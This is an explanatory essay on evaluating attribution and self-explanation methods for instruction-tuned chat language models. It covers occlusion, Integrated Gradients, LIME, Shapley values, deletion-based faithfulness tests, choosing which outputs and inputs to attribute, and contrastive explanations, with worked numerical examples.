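# Evaluating explanations of instruction-tuned chat language models

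## How classifiers were explained, and what instruction tuning changed

An explanation of a language model's output is an account of what led the model to produce it. It can be a set of scores over the words of the input, a description of what happened inside the network, or prose the model itself wrote. Researchers built such explanations well before chat assistants existed, mostly for text classifiers, which take a passage and return one label from a short fixed list (positive or negative, spam or not spam). They also built tests for the explanations, because an explanation can be wrong about the model and there is no known correct explanation to compare it with.

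Most people now encounter language models as instruction-tuned chat models, or chat models for short. To make one, developers further train a language model on instructions, dialogues and human preferences so that it answers users. A chat model writes long answers instead of returning a label as a classifier does, explains itself on request, and may decline an input that looks damaged. Only some of the older methods for explaining classifiers still work for chat models, and it helps to understand the classifier case first to see which ones.

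### One classifier, one sentence

Take a sentiment classifier that returns the probability that a film review is positive, and the review "The film is not bad." A feature attribution, which many papers call saliency, is a score for each part of the input that measures how much that part contributed to the output. Most methods get their scores by changing the input and recording what happens to the output. Suppose the classifier behaves like this (invented numbers, picked to make the effect of negation visible):

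| Input | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| The film is not bad. | 0.80 |
| The film is bad. | 0.10 |
| The film is not. | 0.40 |
| The film is. | 0.50 |

Occlusion, which Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, describe as the simplest definition of its kind, scores a word by how much the prediction changes when that word alone goes missing:

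$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

So "not" gets 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, and "bad" gets 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. According to occlusion, then, "bad" makes the review more positive. This is true only in the sense that "The film is not" scores lower than the whole sentence, and is otherwise an odd result. Occlusion scores each word as if it acted alone. When two words provide the same evidence ("superb, wonderful"), deleting either may change nothing, so both score near zero.

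Gradients avoid deletion. A gradient measures how fast the output moves as one nudges an input value. The trouble is that outputs flatten. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only thing that could have moved the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for "no information", walks in a straight line to the real input $x$, and adds up the gradients on the way:

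$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For text, $x$ holds the numbers (the embedding) that represent each word inside the network, and the baseline $x'$ can be all zeros. A word's score is the sum of the scores of its numbers. The scores satisfy completeness: $\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$. If the model's output for the baseline is 0.50 in the running example, the word scores sum to exactly 0.30.

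Integrated Gradients assumes access to the model's gradients and a neutral baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows how much the attributions depend on the baseline, using the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each variable receives an attribution of one half, but with a baseline of (1, 0), the first receives zero and the second receives one, because only the second differs from its baseline value.

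Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a statistical route. Their method, LIME, deletes random subsets of words many times over, records the classifier's output for each damaged copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with copies close to the original counting for more:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

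Here $z$ is a damaged copy, $z'$ the string of ones and zeros recording which words remain in it, $D$ a distance, $\sigma$ the width of the neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ a penalty that limits how many words may get a score. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. In the running example, if $g$ is fitted to the four versions of the sentence and each deleted word cuts a version's weight to a quarter, "not" gets 0.54 and "bad" gets 0.24. Widening the neighbourhood until all four versions count equally changes the scores to 0.30 and 0, while narrowing it brings them closer to the occlusion scores. LIME assumes that, near this input, the classifier's output is roughly a linear function of which words are present. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that where this assumption fails, there may be no faithful explanation of this type.

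Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. The players here are words, and $v(S)$ is the classifier's output when only the words in the set $S$ are present. Add the words one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each word contributes at the moment it arrives:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

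where $N$ is the set of all $d$ words. When "not" arrives before "bad" it contributes −0.10, and when it arrives after, 0.70, for an average of 0.30. The word "bad" contributes −0.40 or +0.40 depending on the order, for an average of zero.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that among methods that express an output as a base value plus a sum of word scores, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the base value and scores add up to the model's output; an absent word gets a score of zero; and if the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every combination of words, its score does not fall. LIME does not guarantee the first property. In the example above, its linear model gives the full sentence 0.77, while the classifier gives it 0.80.

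Shapley values are hard to compute exactly because the calculation needs the model's output for every subset of words. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, roughly one longish sentence. The method also requires an assumption about what the model would output if a word were absent. The usual shortcut in Lundberg and Lee's framework treats features as independent of one another, which words in a sentence are not.

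| Method | Score for "not" | Score for "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| LIME, with the weights above | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| Shapley values | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The arithmetic in all of these rows is correct. Sarpong and Commey write, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." They report earlier work by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction, across six methods and four tasks, was below 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, Integrated Gradients, also depends on assumptions. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a zero baseline and the input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while a Shapley-style method splits it evenly. They call a preference for either "somewhat subjective".

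Still, attributions were useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This was enough to show, without exact attribution scores, that the classifier was useless outside that dataset.

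### Faithful, plausible, and how to tell

That episode went well because the explanation was both surprising and true, but an explanation can fail to be either. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the model's output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people or matches what they would say. If the sentiment classifier had learned that people who write "film" rather than "movie" tend to leave kinder reviews, an explanation that gave "film" a high score would be faithful but implausible.

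Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst outcome in this case. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because they would need to understand the model well enough not to need the explanation.

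A test of faithfulness therefore has to go through the model. The standard one is the deletion test: remove the parts that an explanation ranks highest and measure how the output changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this into two numbers for a benchmark of seven datasets in which annotators had marked the words or sentences that support each label. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$, and $r$ for the rationale, the set of words that the explanation picks out. Then

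$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the score falls when the rationale is removed from the input, and higher is better. Sufficiency is how much the score falls when the input contains only the rationale, and lower is better.

In the review example, suppose the classifier gives 0.35 to "not" alone and 0.76 to "not bad" alone. An explanation that picks out only "not" has a comprehensiveness of 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 and a sufficiency of 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. One that picks out "not bad" has a comprehensiveness of 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 and a sufficiency of 0.80 − 0.76 = 0.04. Most readers would call "not bad" the better explanation, and it scores better on sufficiency, but "not" scores much better on comprehensiveness. This is because deleting "not" turns the review into a bad one, while deleting both words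 leaves the classifier undecided. A large fall in the score can therefore mean either that the deletion removed evidence or that it created evidence for the other side.

Methods like LIME produce a ranking, not a fixed set of words, so DeYoung and colleagues needed a cut-off. One option in the benchmark is to keep as many top words as human annotators marked on average in that dataset. Another is to delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens in turn and average the falls:

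$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}| + 1} \sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|} \bigl[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\bigr]$$

where $r_k$ holds the tokens up to bin $k$ and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of bins. They also ran the metrics on random scores. That comparison matters, since deleting half of a review will hurt almost any classifier.

Their film-review results show that one explanation method can be more plausible than another without being more faithful. Attention weights (numbers a network computes when it combines information from different words) agreed better with the human-marked words than LIME did, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of ranking agreement. But LIME did better on comprehensiveness, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. LIME and attention were nearly equal on sufficiency (0.093 and 0.097), while random scores did much worse (0.330). This pattern did not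 hold on the benchmark's fact-checking and natural-language-inference datasets, where LIME did better than attention on agreement with people and on both faithfulness metrics.

Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected to this whole procedure in 2017, in the context of images. They pointed out that a score may drop after deletion simply because the network was not trained on such mangled inputs. They could find no empirical test that separated this artefact from a fault in the model or in the attribution method, so they turned to axioms.

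### From base model to chat model

Under a chat model lies a base model, which only continues text. It works on tokens (words or pieces of words), and given the tokens so far it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Someone or something then picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to an input $x$ is a product,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

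and at each step the tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}$, the generated prefix, are as much a part of the model's input as the user's words. A base model given "Is this review positive? The film is not bad." might answer the question. It might also continue with five more reviews, because lists of reviews are common on the web.

In instruction tuning, developers collect instructions paired with good responses and continue training the model on them, so that an answer becomes the likely continuation of a question. In preference training, which follows, annotators compare two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and developers adjust the model to make responses of the preferred kind more probable. Often they first train a separate model to predict the annotators' choices, then train the chat model to produce responses that the separate model scores highly.

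A conversation has a system message that sets the general tone and task, followed by alternating messages from the user and the assistant. The network still takes a single sequence of tokens, so a chat template combines the messages into one text. Huang and colleagues describe this process for open models such as Alpaca and Vicuna (the details for ChatGPT are proprietary). The software puts a role label in front of each message, joins the messages in order, and adds an assistant label at the end with no message after it. The model then continues the text, as a base model does, and the user sees the continuation as the assistant's reply.

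### What that did to explanations

A classifier outputs a number for the evaluator to explain. A chat model asked about a review may instead write "This is a mildly positive review; the double negative suggests faint praise." This output has one probability distribution per token, and most of the tokens are not about sentiment, so there is no single $f(x)$ to explain. With a closed model, even those distributions may be unavailable. Huang and colleagues, working with ChatGPT in 2023, had no access to gradients, so they could not use Integrated Gradients. They asked the model to state its confidence as a decimal and used that as the score.

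The prompt has also become part of the thing under study. Let $M$ be the chat model, $p$ the instructions around the review and $T$ the template. Then the object that classifies reviews is

$$f_p(x) = M(T(p, x))$$

and it changes whenever $p$ does. Two prompts act like two models, and an explanation that is faithful under one need not be faithful under the other. Huang and colleagues ran the same ChatGPT in two arrangements that bring this out. In one, the model first wrote an importance score for each word and then gave its label; in the other, the label came first. When the scores come first they sit in the generated prefix as the model chooses the label, so the explanation can help to cause the answer it explains. When the label comes first, that route is closed, and the scores come after the fact.

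Chat models also explain their own outputs, sometimes without being asked. In an example from Huang and colleagues, ChatGPT classifies a review of a *Lord of the Rings* film as positive and adds, with no request for reasons, that "gorgeously elaborate", "expanded vision" and "Middle-earth" suggest admiration. A model's explanation of its own output is called a self-explanation. Self-explanations read well and take almost no effort to produce.

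How well a chat model's explanation reads is poor evidence of whether it accurately describes the model's computation. Annotators in preference training see the response but not the computation, so they can reward an explanation for being clear and convincing but not for being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg made a similar point in 2020 about small systems in which a text generator learned from human-written explanations. They argued that plausibility dominates in such systems and nothing guarantees faithfulness. Preference training has a different procedure and target, but human approval shapes its explanations too, so the same worry seems to me to apply fully.

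Explanations of chat models therefore take several forms. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field and includes attribution, studies of internal representations and mechanisms, step-by-step reasoning and self-explanation. A somewhat finer division is useful for testing, because each kind of explanation involves a different claim that could turn out false.

| Kind of explanation | What it might look like for "The film is not bad." | Who produces it |
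|---|---|---|
| Token scores | "not" 0.30, "bad" 0.00 | An outside method such as LIME |
| Findings about internals | A direction in the network's activations that tracks negated adjectives | A researcher with access to the network |
| Named words | "The words that decided it were 'not bad'." | The chat model |
| Edited inputs | "Had the review read 'The film is bad', the answer would be negative." | The chat model |
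| Free text | "The double negative signals mild approval." | The chat model |
| Written reasoning | Several steps of working, set down before the answer | The chat model |

A counterfactual is an edited version of the input used to test whether the answer changes. The table's categories overlap slightly. For example, Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT write a number for every word of a review ("entertainment" 0.750, "of" 0.000), which is a self-explanation in the format of token scores. The model generated these numbers the same way it generates any other text, even though they look like measurements.

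### Three assumptions under the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg went through the faithfulness tests of the classifier years and found three assumptions beneath them.

The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make identical decisions. An explanation is also unfaithful if it leads to decisions other than the model's own, which researchers have checked by asking people to predict the model's output from only the input and the explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues set a similar requirement for Integrated Gradients, that any two networks computing the same function must receive identical attributions. This requirement is sensible for scores over inputs, but much less so for findings about a network's internals, where the aim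 may be to learn how two networks reach the same outputs by different means.

The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on two similar inputs if and only if it reasons similarly about both. If a model gives two near-identical reviews the same label, explanations that differ greatly between them therefore count as unfaithful.

Deletion tests, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, need the linearity assumption, which states that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. The five-word review violates this assumption because "bad" contributes −0.40 without "not" and +0.40 with it. Jacovi and Goldberg did not endorse linearity even for classifiers, and they noted that it had already come under justified scrutiny.

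In *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argued that none of the three assumptions holds for self-explanations of large language models, and that the usual perturbation tests are therefore unsuitable for these explanations. It is an opinion paper with no experiments of its own, so its argument rests on its reasoning and the work it cites. The assumptions also never held strictly. Jacovi and Goldberg called them nearly impossible to satisfy in full, called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", and asked for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Showing that an assumption fails for chat models is therefore less damaging than it sounds, unless it fails in a new way or by much more than before.

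Herrewijnen and colleagues cite randomness as a challenge to the model assumption. Chat software usually samples each token from the model's distribution, so the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. This variation in outputs is new, since a classifier's output is normally fixed once training ends, but explanations of classifiers could already vary. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation? (2019)* showed that LIME's random sampling makes its explanations uncertain, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues had described the method as fairly robust to sampling noise. Randomness also seems to be the easiest of the complaints to address. One can compare distributions of answers over many runs, or always take the most probable token, as Huang and colleagues did, although Herrewijnen and colleagues cite work that found variation in hosted systems even under nominally deterministic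 settings. They also cite a finding that models with comparable accuracy can yield quite different explanations. That finding bears only loosely on the assumption, since two equally accurate models can still disagree about many inputs, and it would be just as much of a problem for classifiers.

They object to the prediction assumption on the grounds that chat models are sensitive to their prompts. A change of spacing, capitals or punctuation can alter a model's answer, and so can a request for an explanation or the added words "Please answer this question". Strictly, this does not contradict the assumption. If a missing comma changes the answer, the assumption implies that the reasoning changed too, and a faithful explanation should change with it. The difficulty is that evaluators can no longer rely on their own judgment of which inputs are similar. Jacovi and Goldberg had observed a related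 problem with classifiers, that robustness measures are hard to apply to language because text is discrete and has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. Instructions add a new problem, since classifiers had no prompt to be sensitive to. Merely asking a chat model to explain itself can change the behavior the evaluator is trying to test.

The objection to linearity has two parts that need different answers. The first concerns memorised knowledge. A chat model may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been removed, because it can draw on what it learned in training, such as the reputation of a well-known film. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this can count against the explanation rather than the test: if the model named certain words as its reason but gives the same answer without them, those words were not the basis of the answer. Classifiers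 also had default outputs, which additive methods represent with the base value, the output when no features are present. But the problem is much larger for chat models. A sentiment classifier trained on a few thousand reviews has memorised little, whereas a chat model may return to its original prediction if a film's title is left in the altered text.

Chat models can also refuse to answer, a problem with no precedent in the classifier literature. A two-class sentiment model returns a probability for any string of words, even one that makes no sense. Huang and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes declined to classify reviews with words missing, so they added to the prompt that it did not matter whether the sentence made sense. ChatGPT then kept answering, but the addition also changed $p$. The deletion test therefore ran on a model instructed to tolerate nonsense, while an ordinary user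 of the same system would be asking about the model without that instruction.

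## Fixing which output and which inputs an explanation is about

A chat model that writes a forty-token answer makes forty predictions, and each one has its own causes. A user who asks why the model said something may be asking about one word, the whole answer, or the part of the question that led to it. Scores for one of these can differ greatly from scores for another, and a heatmap of coloured words doesn't show which one its scores are for.

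The factorisation from the previous section, which writes an answer's probability as a product of next-token probabilities, shows why an explanation has to specify both its output and its inputs. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, $\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ is the generated prefix. Each term comes from a classifier whose labels are the whole vocabulary, so explanation methods developed for classifiers apply to it. But $y_1$ is a prediction in the first term and an input in all the others, so anyone explaining the whole answer has to decide whether generated tokens can also receive credit as inputs. This decision doesn't arise with a sentiment classifier, because its output is never one of its inputs.

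### Five choices

In *The Attribution Contract*, Nguyen (2026) proposes that anyone making a claim about feature attribution in generated text should also state five choices, whose initials spell SCOPE.

The output is the text being explained, which can be one token, a phrase or the full answer. The score is the number that the attribution divides among the inputs. It can be a probability, a log probability, or a logit, the raw value that a network computes for each token before converting those values into probabilities. The conditioning is whatever the evaluator holds fixed. The model still receives fixed inputs at their real values, but the method neither perturbs them nor gives them credit.

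The process is how the model generates text. Most chat models write from left to right, but diffusion language models refine the text over several rounds. In Nguyen's example, the blank in "The capital of France is" first becomes "city" and later "Paris", so one can ask which round produced "Paris". The last choice is which features can receive credit: the user's words, the system message, the generated prefix, or some combination.

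Two attributions that differ in any of these choices can disagree without either being wrong, and Nguyen argues that this explains many disagreements in the literature. The toolkits Inseq and Captum typically explain a single next token and allow the prefix to receive credit, whereas ContextCite explains the generation and credits only the prompt. These differences cannot account for all the disagreement, because the six methods that Krishna and colleagues compared disagreed widely when explaining the same predictions.

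### One translation under three settings

Nguyen's main example is the prompt 'Translate to French: "The dog is black."', which the model answers with "Le chien est noir." Suppose an evaluator deletes one word of the prompt at a time and records the probability of each token in that same answer (the numbers are invented):

| Word deleted from the prompt | "Le" | "chien" | "est" | "noir" | Whole answer |
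|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.616 |
| "French" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.063 |
| "dog" | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.011 |
| "black" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.015 |

Suppose also that deleting "est" from the generated prefix lowers the probability of "noir" to 0.01. Each word's score is how much deleting it lowers the log-probability of "noir".

In the next-token setting, the output is "noir", nothing is held fixed, and words in both the prompt and the prefix can receive credit. The word "est" scores highest at $\ln(0.80/0.01) = 4.38$, followed by "black" at 3.69, while "dog" and "French" get 0.05 and 0.03. These scores describe the prediction correctly. After "Le chien" the model would most likely write "est", so "noir" depends heavily on "est" already being there. In Nguyen's own illustration, which uses Integrated Gradients, most of the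 credit also goes to "Le chien est".

The prompt-only setting keeps the same output and score but fixes the prefix, so only the prompt is eligible. Now "black" comes first, which is what someone asking about the meaning of "noir" wanted to know. With single-word deletion, the prompt words keep their scores. With Integrated Gradients, their scores can change, because that method moves all eligible inputs together from the baseline to their real values. Fixing the prefix is the same as using its real value as its baseline, and the product $x_1 x_2$ in the previous section showed how far such a change can shift credit between two inputs.

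In the whole-answer setting, the score is the log-probability of all four tokens, the answer stays fixed, and the prompt is eligible. The order becomes "dog" 4.03, "black" 3.69, "French" 2.28. The word "French" scored almost nothing when only "noir" was being explained, because the preceding words "Le chien est" already established the language. Its score is higher here because the whole answer includes the first token, where "French" did affect the choice of language.

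Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating the generated prefix's score as evidence of how much the prompt mattered. Here, that would mean concluding from the score of 4.38 for "est" that the English sentence had little to do with "noir". The prefix itself depends on the prompt, so a high score for the prefix doesn't show how much the prompt contributed.

Fixing the prefix avoids that mistake but has a cost, as the score for "French" shows: whatever influence the prompt had by way of earlier generated text drops out. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover it. They score every earlier token's effect on every generated token, set negative scores to zero, and scale each generated token's incoming scores to sum to one. Credit that lands on a generated token then passes back to whatever produced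 that token, until all of it rests on the prompt. With the scaled scores in a matrix $A$, the total is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

Suppose an explanation assigns 0.9 of the credit for "Le" to "French" and 0.1 to "black". For "noir", it assigns 0.1 to "French", 0.4 to "black" and 0.5 to "Le". Counting only direct credit for "noir", "black" gets four times as much as "French". If the 0.5 assigned to "Le" is then split between "French" and "black" in the same proportions as the credit for "Le", "French" gets 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 and "black" gets 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

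Walker and Ewetz report that this improved the attributions by 40% on average, and by up to 134%, on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They chose datasets that need several steps of retrieval or reasoning, because their method reduces to the ordinary one when the answer is a single token. Since the method drops negative scores, its explanations omit words that made an answer less likely. They present the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence, not as a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation, and that seems the right way to use it.

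### How much the choices matter in practice

To measure the effect on a real model, Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, an open language model, with 120 prompts from Natural Questions, a dataset of questions that people typed into a search engine. When every token could receive attribution, the question, which most people would assume the explanation was about, received 25%. The tokens of the chat template received 36%, the generated prefix 29%, and the system prompt 10%.

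Making the prefix ineligible also changed the order of the remaining tokens. The rank correlation between the two settings was 0.63, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. An evaluator therefore cannot get the prompt-only ranking by computing scores with all tokens eligible and then removing the prefix.

The choice of score mattered at least as much. Nguyen found rank correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 between attributions to the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same token. This may seem odd, since all three rise together when nothing else changes. The relation between their gradients helps to explain it. With $\ell_j$ for the logit of token $j$ and $p_j$ for its probability,

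$$\nabla \log p_t = (1 - p_t)\Bigl(\nabla \ell_t - \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{p_j}{1 - p_t}\, \nabla \ell_j\Bigr), \qquad \nabla p_t = p_t\, \nabla \log p_t$$

The logit score gives credit to an input that raises every token's logit by the same amount, even though this changes no probability. The log-probability score avoids this by comparing the token with a weighted average of its rivals. But its gradient includes the factor $1 - p_t$, which is close to zero when the model is confident, as instruction-tuned models often are. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that on grade-school mathematics problems, the chat model Gemma4-31B-it gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995, while the base model spread its probability more widely. At 0.995, the factor is 0.005. Integrated Gradients then gets most of its attribution from earlier points on the path,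 where the model is less confident and the input is a blend of the baseline and the real prompt that no user would type. The probability score weights the points on that path in yet another way.

A further problem arose because OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the router can switch subnetworks and the output can jump, but the gradient does not include the jump. For example, a function that equals $x$ up to 0.5 and $x + 0.3$ beyond it has a gradient of 1 everywhere except at the jump. Between 0 and 1, the method therefore assigns 1.0 in credit, although the output rises by 1.3. Nguyen found gaps from expert routing in OLMoE, so completeness failed, meaning that the scores did not add up to the change in the model's output. The 29% for the prefix is therefore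 a share of the credit assigned, not of the model's score.

The rankings from Integrated Gradients were more reliable than the sums. Deleting tokens in ranked order beat random orders on 91% of the targets, and inserting them in ranked order beat random orders on 78%. So a method can violate its own axiom and still provide information about which tokens matter, although random order is a weak baseline.

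These experiments cover one attribution method, short answers and small samples. They are good evidence that the choice of output and inputs can matter a great deal. The particular percentages probably would not hold in other settings, and I expect the prefix's share to grow in long answers because there is more of it.

Nguyen concludes that a test should perturb only the eligible features and measure the same score that the attribution divided among them. For a whole answer, that means re-scoring the original text instead of generating a new one. The section on redesigning the deletion test discusses this choice.

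### Template tokens and the system prompt

The 36% for template tokens needs careful interpretation, because these tokens are markers, such as the one that opens the user's turn, and no user would accept one as a reason. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar concentration in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. When they attributed the errors of Qwen3 models to tokens of the chat prompt, the start-of-sequence token and other special tokens often got disproportionately large scores. They explained this by attention sinks, which are tokens on which a network places attention regardless of their content, and excluded special tokens when scaling the other tokens' scores.

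Still, the markers do play a role. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) located features inside two models that drive refusal and found them most active on the template tokens at the end of the prompt. Deleting those tokens made the models refuse much less. But the drop came from giving the models an input unlike anything in their training, so it doesn't show that the markers cause refusals. The paper suggests that harmful words earlier in the prompt produce the signal, which then shows up on the markers. A template position can therefore be where the model gathers evidence that comes from earlier in the prompt.

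When an explanation is about the user's words, it is sensible to keep the template in the input, fixed and ineligible for credit, because deleting it tests the model on a malformed conversation. If an evaluator does let template tokens receive credit, the report should give their share separately, because leaving it out changes the other shares. In Nguyen's figures, the question has 25% of all the credit, 39% when the template is left out, and 71% when the prefix is left out too, even though the model's behavior is the same in each case.

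The system prompt contains instructions in ordinary language that can be the real reason for an answer. A developer's instruction such as "do not discuss competitors" may explain a reply better than anything the user typed. Evaluators should hold the system prompt fixed when they want to know which of the user's words mattered under it. If they want to know why the assistant behaved as it did, they should count the system prompt among the inputs that could explain the reply, even though the user may never see it.

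### Why this token and not that one

People who ask about an output often want to know why the model produced it instead of a particular alternative. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, explained text classifiers' predictions this way by keeping only the features of the input's representation that separate two labels. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, extended the idea to language models, where a single prediction determines grammar, number, tense and meaning at once.

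Their example is "Can you stop the dog from", which the model continues with "barking". An ordinary attribution gives most credit to "from". That is fair enough, since "from" calls for an "-ing" word, but it explains very little about the choice of verb. Against the alternative "crying", the credit moves to "dog". Against "walking", it moves to "stop". Yin and Neubig call the model's token the target and the alternative the foil. In their deletion version, the score of word $i$ is

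$$S_i = \bigl[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\setminus i})\bigr] - \bigl[q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\setminus i})\bigr]$$

where $y_t$ is the target, $y_f$ the foil, and $q$ the model's output for a token. If $q$ is the logit, the difference $q(y_t) - q(y_f)$ equals $\log(p_t/p_f)$, the log-odds of target against foil. An influence that lifts all logits equally cancels, and the shrinking factor $1 - p_t$ does not appear.

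Yin and Neubig tested contrastive explanations on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, both base models. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", and marked the word that determines which sentence is correct, here "Katherine". Contrastive scores picked out the marked words better than ordinary scores, which did not always do better than random numbers. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the marked word and the prediction. However, this tests plausibility, because it assumes that the model relies on the same word as a grammarian would.

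In a second experiment, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had given a higher probability. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation. Accuracy rose to 64.0% with ordinary gradient scores and 65.6% with contrastive ones. With deletion scores, it was 63.1% for the ordinary version and 64.6% for the contrastive one. The differences between contrastive and ordinary scores were statistically significant but small for someone deciding how much to trust a heatmap.

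For chat models, the harder part is finding the target and foil tokens. Tan and colleagues studied failures of small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks. The target was the first token where a correct answer started to go wrong. The foil had to be a token that corrected the answer when it replaced the target, and the target's logit had to exceed the foil's by more than 1 (odds of about 2.7 to 1). They found such a pair for only 17% of failures on an agent benchmark, about 20% on instruction-following and on coding, and 41% on mathematics.

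Where a target and foil pair existed, the result could be quite clear. In one example, a user asked for a travel itinerary with no commas, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. With the comma as target and "and" as foil, the word "commas" in the instruction did not push this model away from the comma, but it clearly did so in the 4-billion-parameter version. Many of the mathematics failures stayed unexplained. After "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4", the small model wrote 0 where 1 was right, and no weighting of the prompt's words explains how it got the multiplication wrong.

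A contrastive question works well when the model's choice comes down to a single token and has an obvious alternative. If there is no obvious alternative, the evaluator has to invent one, and the attribution will reflect that invention as much as the model's choice.

### An invented fact in a summary

Suppose a chat model summarises a document and names a city that does not occur in it. Nguyen describes someone who runs Integrated Gradients on the city's name, letting both the document and the partial summary receive credit. Most of the credit goes to the summary words just before the name, and the person concludes that the document did not cause the error, which is another instance of the self-attribution fallacy. To learn what in the document led to the name, the person should let only the document receive credit, keep the summary up to the name fixed, and use the log-probability of the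 whole name as the score.

If the name spans several tokens, the first is worth examining separately, since the rest of the name is often easy to predict from it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites a finding by Snel and Oh that the first token of an invented span carries the strongest signal of uncertainty. A contrast helps if the document names a different city, which can serve as the foil, but there is no correct foil if it names none. If an earlier sentence of the summary contains a mistake that led to this one, holding the prefix fixed hides that earlier mistake. The evaluator should then explain the earlier mistake first, or pass credit back through the prefix as Walker and Ewetz do.

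### A refusal

A model's decision to refuse usually shows in the first few tokens of its response. Using the first token as the output is convenient because no generated text comes before it. The candidate inputs should include both the system prompt and the user's message, with the chat template held fixed.

The choice of tokens is less simple. *SDialog* (2025) observes that Llama-3 8B Instruct tends to open its refusals with "I", while its openings to harmless requests vary, with the most common, "Here", averaging a probability of 0.26. So there is a natural target but no single natural foil. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) deals with this by using two sets of openers, $\mathcal{R}$ for refusal ("I", "Sorry", "cannot" and others) and $\mathcal{C}$ for compliance ("Sure", "Here", "First" and others). A contrastive score over such sets is

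$$\log \sum_{j \in \mathcal{R}} e^{\ell_j} - \log \sum_{j \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\ell_j}$$

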